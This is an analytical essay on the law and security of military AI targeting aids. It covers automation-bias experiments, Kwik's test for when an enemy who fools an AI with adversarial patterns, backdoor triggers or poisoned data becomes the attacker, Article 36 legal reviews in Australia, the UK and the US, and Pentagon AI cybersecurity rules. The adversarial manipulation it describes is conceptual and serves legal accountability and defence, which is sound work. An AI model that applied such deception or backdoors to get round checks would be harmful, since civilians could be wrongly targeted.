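Armed forces often respond to concerns about insecure AI by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Whether this approval is enough depends partly on how easily automation bias leads that person to accept a bad recommendation.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

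People with middling familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The estimated chance of switching rose from 19 per cent at the lowest level of familiarity to a peak of 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent at the highest level. Because some of the advice was right, these figures measure how much it influenced people, not how often it led them into error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, counting only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent) for the public.

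Those totals include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. For the trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These figures are better for judging human review as a defence against manipulation.

Cadets therefore seem to resist bad advice better than civilians do, though it is unclear why. Their training may have helped, but the academy also selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the civilians did. They were also students answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

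The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for one still in testing). Trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible, but a favourable legal review could have the same effect on officers, and an enemy who has found a way around the tests would benefit from their trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review finding that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. An aid with a backdoor can be highly accurate until the enemy displays the trigger, so its users may have little practice in doubting it.

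Other evidence is mixed. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when an artificial agent disagreed at random. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant reported following the AI blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

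In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the automated tracking and identification systems, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

In the earlier example of 50 patterned civilian trucks, the aid makes 20 wrong recommendations. Going by the cadets' result, reviewers who accept 8.3 per cent of these would approve between one and two wrongful strikes, and reviewers who accept 18.2 per cent would approve between three and four. Human review prevents most but not all of the harm in this example.

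Real reviewers may well do worse than the participants in the aircraft test, who gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer often sees the recommendation first. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system didn't alert them, for example to civilians in a building.

Greipl adds that people are likely to miss an error that matches their own assumptions. A system that looks for threats in the way people walk may misidentify a disabled civilian as a threat, and an officer who also finds that gait suspicious may agree. An enemy could exploit this by planting errors that look plausible. Greipl thinks safeguards such as time for critical review may reduce these risks but are unlikely to be sufficient.

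### When does the deceiver become the attacker?

Normally the force that fires is the attacker, even if an enemy's smokescreen or decoy causes its bomb to miss the target. If a hacker takes complete control of a drone and shoots civilians with it, the hacker is the attacker. Manipulation of an AI system often falls between these cases, because the enemy influences the result without controlling the system. Kwik worries that each side could then call the other the attacker, and that neither would take precautions.

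Kwik's framework addresses this by looking at what the deceiver wanted and could foresee:

1. Identify the deceiver's aim, for example to hide its own troops or to divert fire.
2. Ask what death, injury or damage the deceiver intended or could foresee. A sticker isn't violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly treat an act with violent effects as an attack under Article 49.
3. If the deceiver intended or could foresee such harm, treat the manipulation as its own attack. The deceiver must then verify the targets, weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions.
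4. If not, treat the manipulation as a countermeasure. The user of the system remains the attacker, with all an attacker's duties.

In the table, a "false positive" is a target the system should not have selected, and a "false negative" is one it should have selected but didn't.

| Kwik's category | The deceiver's aim | Is the manipulation an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Make the system strike its own side | Yes |
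| Civilian false positive | Make it strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Agnostic false positive | Make it waste fire on anything else | Yes, if the harm is foreseeable |
| False negative | Protect the deceiver's own forces | Usually not, but arguably yes if it seriously impairs the user's military capacity |
| Random drop | Make the system less accurate in any way | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

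A hypothetical case written for the Lieber Institute shows how the test works. A state called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with AI sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, 3D-prints turtle figurines with a pattern that causes the guns to misidentify them as rifles, and a vendor gives them to people at the market. The guns kill dozens of these people on their way home. Beta intended this, so handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through Alpha's guns. Beta broke Article 51(2), which forbids making civilians the object of attack.

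Diverted fire is harder to classify. Suppose Beta makes Alpha's armed drones see tanks that aren't there, so that they waste their ammunition while Beta's column advances. Beta doesn't care whether the shots hit trees, barrels or people. If the false tanks appear in an empty field, Beta may foresee no harm to civilians, but if they appear beside a busy market, it can expect some of the shots to kill civilians. Kwik would treat the deception beside the market as Beta's attack even though Beta didn't want to hurt anyone.

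This rule goes further than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding text published by a group of experts in 2020. Under the manual, responsibility passes to a hacker who *intends* a system to strike indiscriminately. A hacker who only foresees that result may breach lesser duties of care, but the user apparently remains the attacker. Boothby similarly holds that someone who "parries" an attack, redirecting its violence away from the intended object without choosing a new one, doesn't take on an attacker's duties. Kwik argues for a stricter rule because even a careful user often can't detect the manipulation in time, so civilians need the deceiver to take precautions.

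If Beta poisons a model that Alpha might use next month, Beta can't know where Alpha will use it or who will be nearby. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to expect Beta to assess proportionality for such hypothetical uses. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because Beta chooses when and where to display the trigger and can see who is there.

When an AI system only recommends targets, an officer's decision comes between the manipulation and the harm. In the Lieber Institute post, Kwik leaves open how much that decision should affect responsibility, and asks whether the officer acted reasonably and whether the enemy could foresee that the officer would follow the bad advice. A strike on a mislabelled flour truck is easy for Beta to foresee if it knows that Alpha's officers approve targets within seconds, but less so if it knows that they inspect every truck by drone. A force's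 reputation for careful checks could therefore reduce its enemy's responsibility for a strike that those checks fail to prevent.

### Ruses, perfidy and imaginary civilians

Deceiving an enemy is usually lawful, but Article 37(2) permits ruses of war only if they break no other rule. A pattern that merely makes a military truck hard to detect is probably a modern form of camouflage.

Perfidy is different because it abuses the protection the law gives to certain people. Under Article 37(1), a party may not kill, injure or capture an opponent by inviting the opponent to believe that the law protects someone, intending to betray that belief. For example, soldiers might wear sunglasses that make an AI system label them as Red Cross staff, and then shoot the troops who let them approach.

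Kwik doubts that using the sunglasses is perfidy if they fool only an autonomous tank, because a machine follows its programming and has no beliefs to betray. Perfidy is easier to argue if an officer sees the label and cancels a strike. On this view, the same trick could be perfidy against a targeting aid but not against an autonomous weapon, which is odd because it can kill people either way.

The deceiver's knowledge may also matter. Beta may have found by experiment that Alpha's system ignores soldiers in these sunglasses, without knowing whether the system labels them "Red Cross" or "tree". It would then be hard to show that Beta meant to abuse a protected status.

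A pattern can also make the enemy's system show civilians in a military compound where there are none. Human shielding means using protected people to deter an attack. Kwik's first instinct is that using the pattern isn't human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger. Kwik compares it to a false rumour that civilians live beside an arms depot. The false reports may still endanger real civilians later, if officers begin to dismiss true reports of people near a target.

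### The defender's own precautions

A ruse that is normally lawful can be unlawful because of where it is carried out. Article 58 requires each party, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations. It must try to move them away from military objectives and avoid placing such objectives in densely populated areas. A force that puts a dummy gun beside an occupied farmhouse has probably broken this rule if it could have used an empty field.

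The words "under its control" limit Article 58. In the turtle case, the townspeople live under Alpha's occupation, so the article protects them mainly from Alpha's failures. Alpha should monitor its sentry guns and stop them if they begin to shoot shoppers. Beta has other duties even if its deception isn't an attack. Kwik points to the basic rule of distinction in Article 48 and the duty of constant care in Article 57(1). Under these rules, Beta may not use a trick that will obviously make a weapon fire uncontrollably in a crowded street.

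These duties are less demanding than the rules on attack. If the manipulation is only a countermeasure, Beta doesn't have to decide whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Beta's obligations therefore depend heavily on how foreseeable the harm has to be, which Kwik accepts that lawyers have not settled.

### Objections to shifting responsibility

If responsibility passes to the deceiver, the user has less reason to secure its own system. A state could skip expensive tests, field a fragile decision aid and blame civilian deaths on enemy interference. Kwik tries to prevent this by requiring users to monitor their systems and keep checking their reliability, even when the other side counts as the attacker. But Kwik limits this duty to foreseeable and identifiable manipulation, and a state is unlikely to identify manipulation if it never looks for it.

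The limit works only if it refers to what a careful user would have found. Kwik's own comparison supports this, since a state that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is easier to blame than one that protected its data well but was still compromised by a sophisticated backdoor.

When an enemy manipulates a targeting aid, it makes more sense to hold both sides to the rules than to say that responsibility shifts to the enemy, because the officer who approves a strike keeps an attacker's duties whatever the enemy has done. The enemy is then responsible for sending fire towards civilians, and the side using the aid is responsible for any check it could have made but didn't.

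Kwik's test may also cover too much traditional deception. During the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, presumably to draw the bombs away from military targets. If Britain could foresee the deaths, a foreseeability test would seem to make it the attacker of its own people. Boothby's idea of a parry avoids that result. Kwik relies on AI patterns often being imperceptible, but a good false report can be just as hard to detect, so it isn't clear why the stricter rule should apply only to AI.

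Responsibility is also hard to prove, because the test depends on what the deceiver knew and wanted. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technique used. Someone who triggers a backdoor in a crowded street almost certainly wanted the result. But an enemy can remove an adversarial sticker after the strike, and usually only the user can examine the system. Kwik therefore urges users to keep proper records. Outsiders should treat those records with some caution, since the state that holds them may also benefit from blaming its enemy.

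### State responsibility and criminal liability

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and it must pay compensation for violating the Protocol if the case demands it. A claimant doesn't have to find one guilty officer. The fault may be spread among a ministry that withheld a warning, a headquarters that allowed no time for checks and an analyst who accepted the recommendation. The state that manipulated the recommendation and the state that carelessly acted on it can both be responsible for the same deaths.

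Criminal liability requires more, because under Article 85 the most serious breaches are war crimes only if a person commits them wilfully. For an indiscriminate attack, that person must also know that it will cause excessive civilian harm. An officer who honestly mistook a flour truck for an ammunition carrier will usually lack the necessary intent or knowledge, even if the mistake was careless. Beta's commanders in the turtle case have no such defence, because they wanted the civilians to die.

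Recklessness is the difficult area between an honest mistake and intent. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack at Minab. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, notes that the mission rejected the possibility that the school there was hit by accident in an attack on a military facility next door. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (Ynet, 2026) reports that the investigators said US forces had acted recklessly. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

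According to EconoTimes, the retired US general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. If so, that person decided upon the attack within the meaning of Article 57, but that alone doesn't establish a crime. A court would need to know what the person had seen, what doubts the data should have raised and which checks were possible.

Senior officials may be harder to hold liable. Article 86 makes superiors liable if they had information from which they should have concluded that a subordinate was committing a breach, and they failed to take feasible steps to stop it. But if the subordinates did everything feasible with the information they had, they may have committed no breach. An official who withheld a warning about a dangerous patch could then escape liability under Article 86, while the state might still have to pay compensation for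 the deaths.

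## How do states carry out legal reviews?

Officers can only take account of a targeting aid's weak points if someone found them before the aid entered service. A legal review is one chance to find them, but Article 36 doesn't prescribe how a state should conduct the review. The usual method comes from the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006), which drew on the treaty text and on the practice of the few states that had disclosed their procedures. Government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts.

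The guide predates today's machine learning. In July 2019, *Keeping up with conflict*, an article in The Strategist, said an update was on the way. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the method broadly accepted but asked whether it was enough for autonomous weapons. Buchan still relied on the 2006 edition in 2026, so it remains the natural baseline.

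### From the first question to the decision

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy an aid that finds supply trucks in drone video and proposes which ones to strike.

The state first decides whether Article 36 covers the aid. Lawand advises officials who are unsure to ask the reviewing authority. This is sensible, because a purchasing office with a deadline has a reason to decide that the aid is ordinary software. An item counts as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time, even if an ally has used it for years.

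Next, the reviewer looks for a rule that bans or restricts this kind of item. Such rules exist for poison, chemical and biological weapons, expanding bullets and lasers designed to blind, among others. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, so reviewers in two countries can correctly reach different answers about the same landmine. No treaty specifically bans or restricts targeting software, so the truck aid passes this step quickly.

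The reviewer then turns to the general rules. Some, such as the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, have little to do with software. Distinction and proportionality matter much more, but commanders normally apply those rules when they plan or carry out an attack, and a reviewer can't know in advance whether a bus will be beside the truck. Lawand proposes asking whether forces could use the item lawfully in foreseeable situations, given its characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects. For example, a weapon with a very wide destructive radius may be hard to use lawfully against targets among civilians. For the truck aid, the reviewer should ask whether officers could still tell an ammunition truck from a flour truck, given the aid's errors and the time the planned procedure allows.

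The review can end in several ways:

- The reviewer approves the item without limits.
- The reviewer approves it with conditions of use. Buchan's example is an autonomous incendiary weapon that forces may use against structures and empty vehicles, but not against people.
- The reviewer asks for changes to the item before approving it.
- The reviewer refuses approval.

Lawand says that conditions should go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where the people using the item will find them. Buchan cites a 2023 expert meeting on autonomous weapons where several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know what the reviewers had assumed, including about the threat. This is particularly important for security, because if the reviewers assumed that the enemy had no copy of the aid's model and a copy then leaks, officers need to know that the approval depended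 on that assumption.

If the reviewer rejects a weapon, the state should not buy it. Lawand finds it difficult to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable decision, because the reviewer determines what the law allows. In 2006 Sweden and the United States had procedures for appealing or reviewing a decision. The guide says that anyone who hears an appeal should also know IHL and decide on legal grounds, so a minister shouldn't overturn a rejection just because the army wants the equipment.

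### Reviewers and their evidence

Six states had given the ICRC their review rules by 2006. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used standing committees, while Australia and the United States gave the task to a senior military lawyer who consulted specialists. The treaty permits either arrangement.

The law may even permit a battlefield commander to carry out the review with a legal adviser. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding text on the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought a legal adviser's opinion could replace a formal review. Buchan doubts that this would work for AI, because a commander in the field may not have the technical knowledge or be able to reach people who do.

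The review committees that states had in 2006 were suited to assessing weapons that wound people. Belgium's included a military doctor, and Sweden's had members from the Surgeon-General's office as well as weapons researchers. Norway's included operational planners, logistics staff and the defence research institute. A committee reviewing a targeting aid needs a doctor less than it needs someone who can test a model and someone who knows how officers will use the aid.

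The guide lists four kinds of evidence: a technical description, technical performance, effects on health and effects on the environment. Test results for an AI model would naturally go under performance, which includes the "accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism". The list doesn't mention cyber attacks or deception, so a reviewer who followed it literally could approve the truck aid because it scored well on clean images.

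Reviewers may already have the power to ask for more evidence. Lawand recommends that they be able to request any further information and order any tests they need. Under the US Army's 1979 regulation, developers had to carry out experiments if the Judge Advocate General, the service's top lawyer, requested them. The regulation gave wound studies as an example, but a similar power would allow a reviewer to order testers to try to fool a model.

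Evidence is harder to obtain when a state buys a finished product. The state can't rely on another state's review or on the vendor's opinion that the product is lawful. McClelland, a British reviewer, warned that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". Lawand recommends getting all the relevant data from the vendor before the purchase. A vendor may have commercial reasons to withhold its training data, so the state has the best chance of getting it before signing the contract.

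### The timing of a review

Article 36 applies at four stages. Buchan explains that the review can be light at first and should become more intensive during development. The last check can be fairly short if the earlier findings were favourable. The table also shows what a bad finding about security could still change.

| Stage | What the reviewer can examine | What a bad finding could still change |
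|---|---|---|
| Study | The idea and its intended use | Almost everything, including whether to continue |
| Development | Prototypes, training and test results | The design, the training data and the tests |
| Acquisition | The product and the vendor's data | The terms of the contract, or the decision to buy |
| Adoption | The final version and the planned procedures | Mainly the conditions of use |

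Lawand recommends that a state producing a weapon complete reviews at the design and development stages, before it signs the production contract. The aim is to avoid spending years on a weapon that turns out to be unlawful. A state that buys commercial software often becomes involved at the acquisition stage, after the vendor has chosen the data and trained the model.

A late review pressures the reviewer to add conditions instead of asking for a redesign. Suppose tests just before adoption show that a printed patch makes the truck aid mark civilian trucks as targets. Retraining the model might take six months, while a condition that officers must inspect every truck by drone takes an afternoon to write. The condition may be a good solution, but it moves the work from the developer to officers who may have little time for it. If the force doesn't have enough drones, some officers will probably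 ignore the condition.

### Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States

Australia and the United Kingdom are parties to Additional Protocol I, and the United States is not. The three states also differ in how they carry out legal reviews.

| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 36 | Article 36 | Pentagon policy |
| Reviewing body | Defence Legal, the department's lawyers | Military lawyers in the Ministry of Defence | The Judge Advocate General of the service acquiring the weapon |
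| Scope | New or materially modified weapons, means and methods | New weapons, means and methods, and changes to a system's use or capability | Weapons and weapon systems |
| Treatment of AI | AI policy refers to legal review, and reviews of autonomous weapons continue in service | A 2022 policy on human involvement, which ministers are re-examining | A directive on autonomy in weapon systems |
| Cyber security | A principle of the AI policy | A design criterion for the new targeting network | A design requirement for autonomous weapons |

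**Australia** has the clearest published process. A rule that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom of information law requires staff to involve Defence Legal at every formal decision point, from study to acquisition. The rule also binds contractors whose contracts include it. No new weapon, means or method may enter service without a legal review. According to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, Australia shares the ICRC's view that the duty to review follows from Common Article 1.

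Australia's 2005 instruction included "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon, which suggests a fairly wide view of what needs review, but it did not address software that only advises. The department published a new guide in April 2024. Buchan quotes one of its possible findings, that use of the item is "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". A reviewer can use this finding to approve a targeting aid and still require, for example, a second source before any strike.

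Australia's defence AI policy commits the armed forces to reviewing weapons and means of warfare that use AI. Cyber Daily reports that the policy's principles include "reliable and secure" use, but the principle alone doesn't specify what evidence of security a reviewer should demand. The policy also requires staff to document who becomes accountable when a system moves from acquisition into service, which is a good time to pass on warnings about known weaknesses.

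Australia also accepts that a cyber capability can itself need review as a weapon, means or method, according to the Cyber Policy Portal. Such a review covers software that Australia might use against an enemy's computers, and a reviewer can examine it thoroughly without considering how an enemy might attack Australia's own systems.

**The United Kingdom** reviews weapons in stages as a project moves from concept to purchase. The military lawyers who conduct the reviews work at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre. Britain conducts its own review even when another country's forces already use the equipment. If it bought a US targeting aid, its review might be the first, because the US may never have treated the aid as a weapon. The reviewers also consider how the law is likely to develop, so that the ministry doesn't buy something that a new treaty will soon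 restrict.

Published British material treats security mainly as an engineering matter. The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which sets out problems to solve for a new military network, tells designers to "assume automation; prove trust". It asks for "robust security and transparency" as the means of proving trust, and for audit trails that nobody can alter. These audit trails would be very useful to a legal reviewer, but the book's criteria are written for designers. Sari and Evans found that the assurance passages of the ministry's AI guidance don't mention the law.

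**The United States** conducts legal reviews in two stages. In a statement that CCDCOE quotes, the US government says it first evaluates whether the law of war would prohibit any use of a new weapon, and that lawyers later review the specific operations that use it. Under rules that the ICRC collected in 2006, the Judge Advocate General of the service acquiring the weapon carried out the first review, usually in coordination with the other services. The Navy's instruction barred it from acquiring or fielding a weapon without this review.

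This division creates a security problem. A targeting aid that misreads some painted trucks will rarely be unlawful in every use, so it would pass the early review even if it counted as a weapon. The lawyer who advises on a strike can consider the particular circumstances but has no time to examine the model. Article 36 addresses this problem by requiring the early review to consider whether use would be unlawful in "some" circumstances as well as in all. A US reviewer could do the same as good practice, but the published description doesn't require it.

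US rules on autonomous weapons are much more specific about interference than a general principle that AI should be secure. The Pentagon's January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 required developers to test these weapons against adversaries who take realistic countermeasures, and to build in cyber security and protection against tampering. It listed cyber attacks, spoofing, decoys and infiltration of suppliers as possible causes of failure. However, the directive applied to weapon systems, so it probably didn't cover an aid that only puts suggestions on an officer's screen.

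### Review without a legal duty

The United States began formal weapons reviews in 1974, three years before Article 36 existed, and its law of war manual still describes them as Defense Department policy. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that Article 36 did not bind it, but that it considered reviews the best way to keep its forces from acquiring unlawful weapons.

Both states have practical reasons to review their weapons. The ban on indiscriminate attacks binds them as customary law, and a weapon they can't use lawfully is a waste of money. But they would lose some freedom if they accepted Article 36 as customary law. The United States might have to review means and methods of warfare, including Maven, and other states could object if it didn't. This may help explain their position, although neither has given it as a reason.

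There is a reasonable case that the duty is customary. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, especially when successive treaties contain the same rule, and most states have joined the Protocol. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 had already addressed the assessment of future weapons, but it only committed its parties to reach an understanding about future inventions, which is much weaker than requiring each state to conduct its own reviews.

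Buchan sees two problems with this case. Many members of the Protocol apparently don't conduct reviews. Courts also give particular weight to the practice of states outside a treaty, and that practice offers little support here.

Lawand argues instead that because a state must not use unlawful weapons, it has to check whether its weapons are lawful. This is a good argument for conducting reviews but a weaker one for a separate legal duty to conduct them. Similarly, a driver must not exceed the speed limit and would be wise to check the speedometer, but failing to check it isn't an offence in itself.

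The distinction matters because a government can change its own policy. If the Pentagon stopped reviewing weapons, it would break its own rules but not Article 36, whereas Australia would breach the treaty if it stopped.

### How many states conduct reviews?

In 2019, The Strategist estimated that fewer than 20 countries had formal mechanisms for legal review, and there appears to be no newer worldwide count. The ICRC's undated page *Review of new weapons* also says that only a few countries are known to have such mechanisms.

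The estimate implies that at most about one member of the Protocol in ten was known to comply, since the United States and Israel review weapons but aren't members. The true number is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much. Some states may arrange a review only when they buy something unusual, and others may conduct reviews without announcing them. Even France and the United Kingdom, which told the ICRC in 2006 that they reviewed weapons, did not provide their instructions for doing so.

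There is some sign of growth since 2019. National Defence's *Chief of the Defence Staff/Deputy Minister Directive for Article 36 Legal Review* (2024) records that a Canadian directive on reviews went to the deputy minister for signature in September 2024. A directive doesn't guarantee good reviews, but it makes it harder for a purchasing office to claim it was never told to request one.

### Secrecy and expertise

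States tend to conduct reviews in secret and classify the results. Buchan accepts that national security can justify this secrecy, but says it leads to reviews of uneven depth and to doubts about whether states carry them out at all. Article 84 of the Protocol requires members to share their review procedures with one another, but not their findings.

States have more reason to keep security findings secret than most other findings, because a report that describes which paint pattern fools a detector would help an enemy use it. But a state could safely publish more about its review process, including whether it reviews targeting aids, whether independent testers try to deceive them, and how often reviewers attach conditions or refuse approval.

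States can make at least some information about their legal reviews public. According to a 2001 presentation that Lawand cites, most US review reports were unclassified, and the public could request them. Sweden's reports fell under its law on public access, with exceptions for sensitive information. These practices may have changed since, and they concerned conventional weapons more than software. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices, and Australia has published its 2024 guide.

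A shortage of technical knowledge is a harder problem because publishing procedures won't solve it. Even when experts help reviewers, a good test record can mislead them. If nobody can explain how a model distinguishes combatants from civilians, Buchan warns, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement". For example, a detector might recognise military trucks mainly by the dirt roads in its training images, and fail when an enemy parks them on tarmac.

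A small defence ministry may have nobody who can find such a flaw, and the people who understand the model best often work for the vendor. A reviewer who asks only the vendor's engineers whether the aid is secure does not get an independent opinion. The ministry could hire outside testers or borrow them from an ally, but they would need access to the model, which the vendor's contract may not allow.

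### The US debate in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that emphasised speed and lethality, mandated "any lawful use" of AI and directed officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. If lawfulness is the main limit on how the department may use AI, its legal reviews become more important. But careful reviews take time, so officials may see them as one of those barriers.

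*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) described steps in the Senate that summer to regulate and restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, and concluded that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians. Congress could also require legal reviews of targeting aids by statute, so that the Pentagon could not drop them simply by changing a directive.

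*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published in November by lawyers outside the government, sets out what Congress should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. Questions that follow from the US rules include whether any part of Maven has gone through a weapons review and whether the testers tried to make it recommend civilian targets. Congressional committees are better placed than outside lawyers to find out because they can receive classified answers.

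### British plans for a targeting network

The British debate concerns the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network that will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives a hypothetical example. A Royal Navy ship detects several drones approaching a British base on an island and destroys some of them. Data about the rest passes automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

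*The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI on 3 November 2026, calls the network a "targeting superstructure" that must work across land, air and sea. According to the paper, the network's success depends partly on trust, as well as on aligning organisations and technology. Legal reviewers will find it difficult to decide what to review, because several companies will supply the parts and the ministry intends to keep improving them. Separate reviews of the ship's sensor, the headquarters software and the interceptor might find nothing wrong, yet miss that false data from one could pass unchecked through the others.

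The role of human decision-makers may also change. The *Financial Times* article "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval" reports that ministers are re-examining whether people must always choose the targets. The UK's 2022 policy promised "context-appropriate human involvement". Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but also that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required".

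Removing that person would change the network, or at least part of it, from a targeting aid into an autonomous weapon system, which Article 36 clearly covers. It would also invalidate any approval that depended on human confirmation. The reviewer would have to reassess the risk of manipulation, because an attacker who could fool the software would no longer have to get past an officer too.

*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. A second article, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published in November, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This failure would also weaken legal reviews. Without reliable records of whom its strikes have killed, the ministry can't compare a targeting aid's errors in tests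 with its errors in war, and a reviewer may never learn that an enemy has been exploiting a weakness the tests missed.

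## Which technical security standards already apply to military AI?

Defence ministries already check the security of their software, mainly to protect secrets and keep systems running, and a legal reviewer who wants evidence about a targeting aid's security could ask to see the records. Kajander and colleagues consider technical standards alongside the legal requirements for weapon systems in general. For a targeting aid, the reviewer also needs to know whether a standard covers attacks on the model or only attacks on the computers and networks around it.

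Traditional security standards mostly cover computers and networks. They deal with passwords, encryption, updates and logs, which help protect against a hacker who wants to change a truck's coordinates. But an enemy could mislead a targeting aid by painting a pattern on the truck, which requires no access to the aid's computers. The aid could therefore meet all these requirements and still recommend the wrong target.

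### Security approval in the United States

The Pentagon's basic rule is Instruction 8510.01, which sets out its Risk Management Framework. No system may begin operating until a designated official has authorised it. The process has seven steps:

1. Staff establish what the system is for and what information it uses and produces.
2. They grade the damage that would follow if someone stole that information, altered it or blocked access to it.
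3. They choose controls to match. A control is a particular safeguard, such as checking that nobody has changed a file.
4. They put the controls in place.
5. Assessors check whether the controls work.
6. The authorising official approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses.
7. Staff monitor the system while it is in use.

Much of this comes from civilian practice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, wrote the general version of the framework and the catalogue of controls that the military list builds on.

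The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's cybersecurity risk management process to AI. It creates no new policy, and Pentagon organisations may apply it as they choose if they comply with the underlying instructions. It covers threats to the model, including poisoned data, backdoors, evasion attacks and reverse engineering, and draws heavily on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Its main text lists evasion among the threats to development, although evasion, such as painting a truck to mislead a system, matters most once the system is in use. For systems in use, the text refers more broadly to "adversarial data manipulation".

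Officials authorise the computers that host a model rather than the model itself. Staff add the results of a separate assessment of the model to the file that the authorising official reads. The file should show where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and what security scans and tests found. A US legal reviewer would probably find this file more useful than any of the standards behind it.

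The guide applies to any AI system that the Pentagon operates, whether or not it is a weapon. Maven therefore needs a security authorisation even if lawyers never treat it as a weapon system. The guide isn't retroactive, but organisations should apply it, where feasible, when they update older systems.

A legal reviewer still shouldn't treat an authorisation as proof that an enemy can't manipulate the aid. Scans look for known software faults, so they would miss a painted pattern that fools a detector. The guide recommends testing in realistic, contested conditions and says performance figures should inform authorising officials' decisions, but it also states that these officials "are not responsible for model performance". Such a pattern could easily go unaddressed, because the security staff and the engineers who measure performance may each regard it as the other's problem.

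In the guide's process, lawyers advise on contracts, data-sharing agreements and liability, and check that agreements protect data and intellectual property. These tasks are useful, but a lawyer could complete them all without considering whether the aid might mistake a flour truck for an ammunition carrier.

The Pentagon's *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025), issued under the department's new name, introduced a five-phase approach that emphasises continuous monitoring and defence "at operational speed". The defence association AFCEA reports that Congress has also required a faster review for products that need authority to operate. Faster approval would help a force fix known weaknesses quickly, but it could leave less time to look for unknown ones.

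### What Congress required for 2026

Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including model tampering, planted instructions, model theft, attacks through suppliers and "model serialization attacks", in which a model file carries hostile code. The section also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026 on current practices and their gaps.

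US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework and then change its procurement rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. Besides the finished software, the framework covers source code, model weights (the internal numbers that training sets), training data and the software used to test whether a model is trustworthy. Congress set a 180-day deadline for a progress report but none for the framework itself.

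Neither section mentions evasion attacks. Both lists are open-ended, so the Pentagon could add them, and Section 1512 also calls for testing standards that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". An official could reasonably decide either way whether that wording covers an enemy who repaints its own truck. The lists seem better suited to attacks on software and data than to deception in front of a camera, although deception has the clearest record in war.

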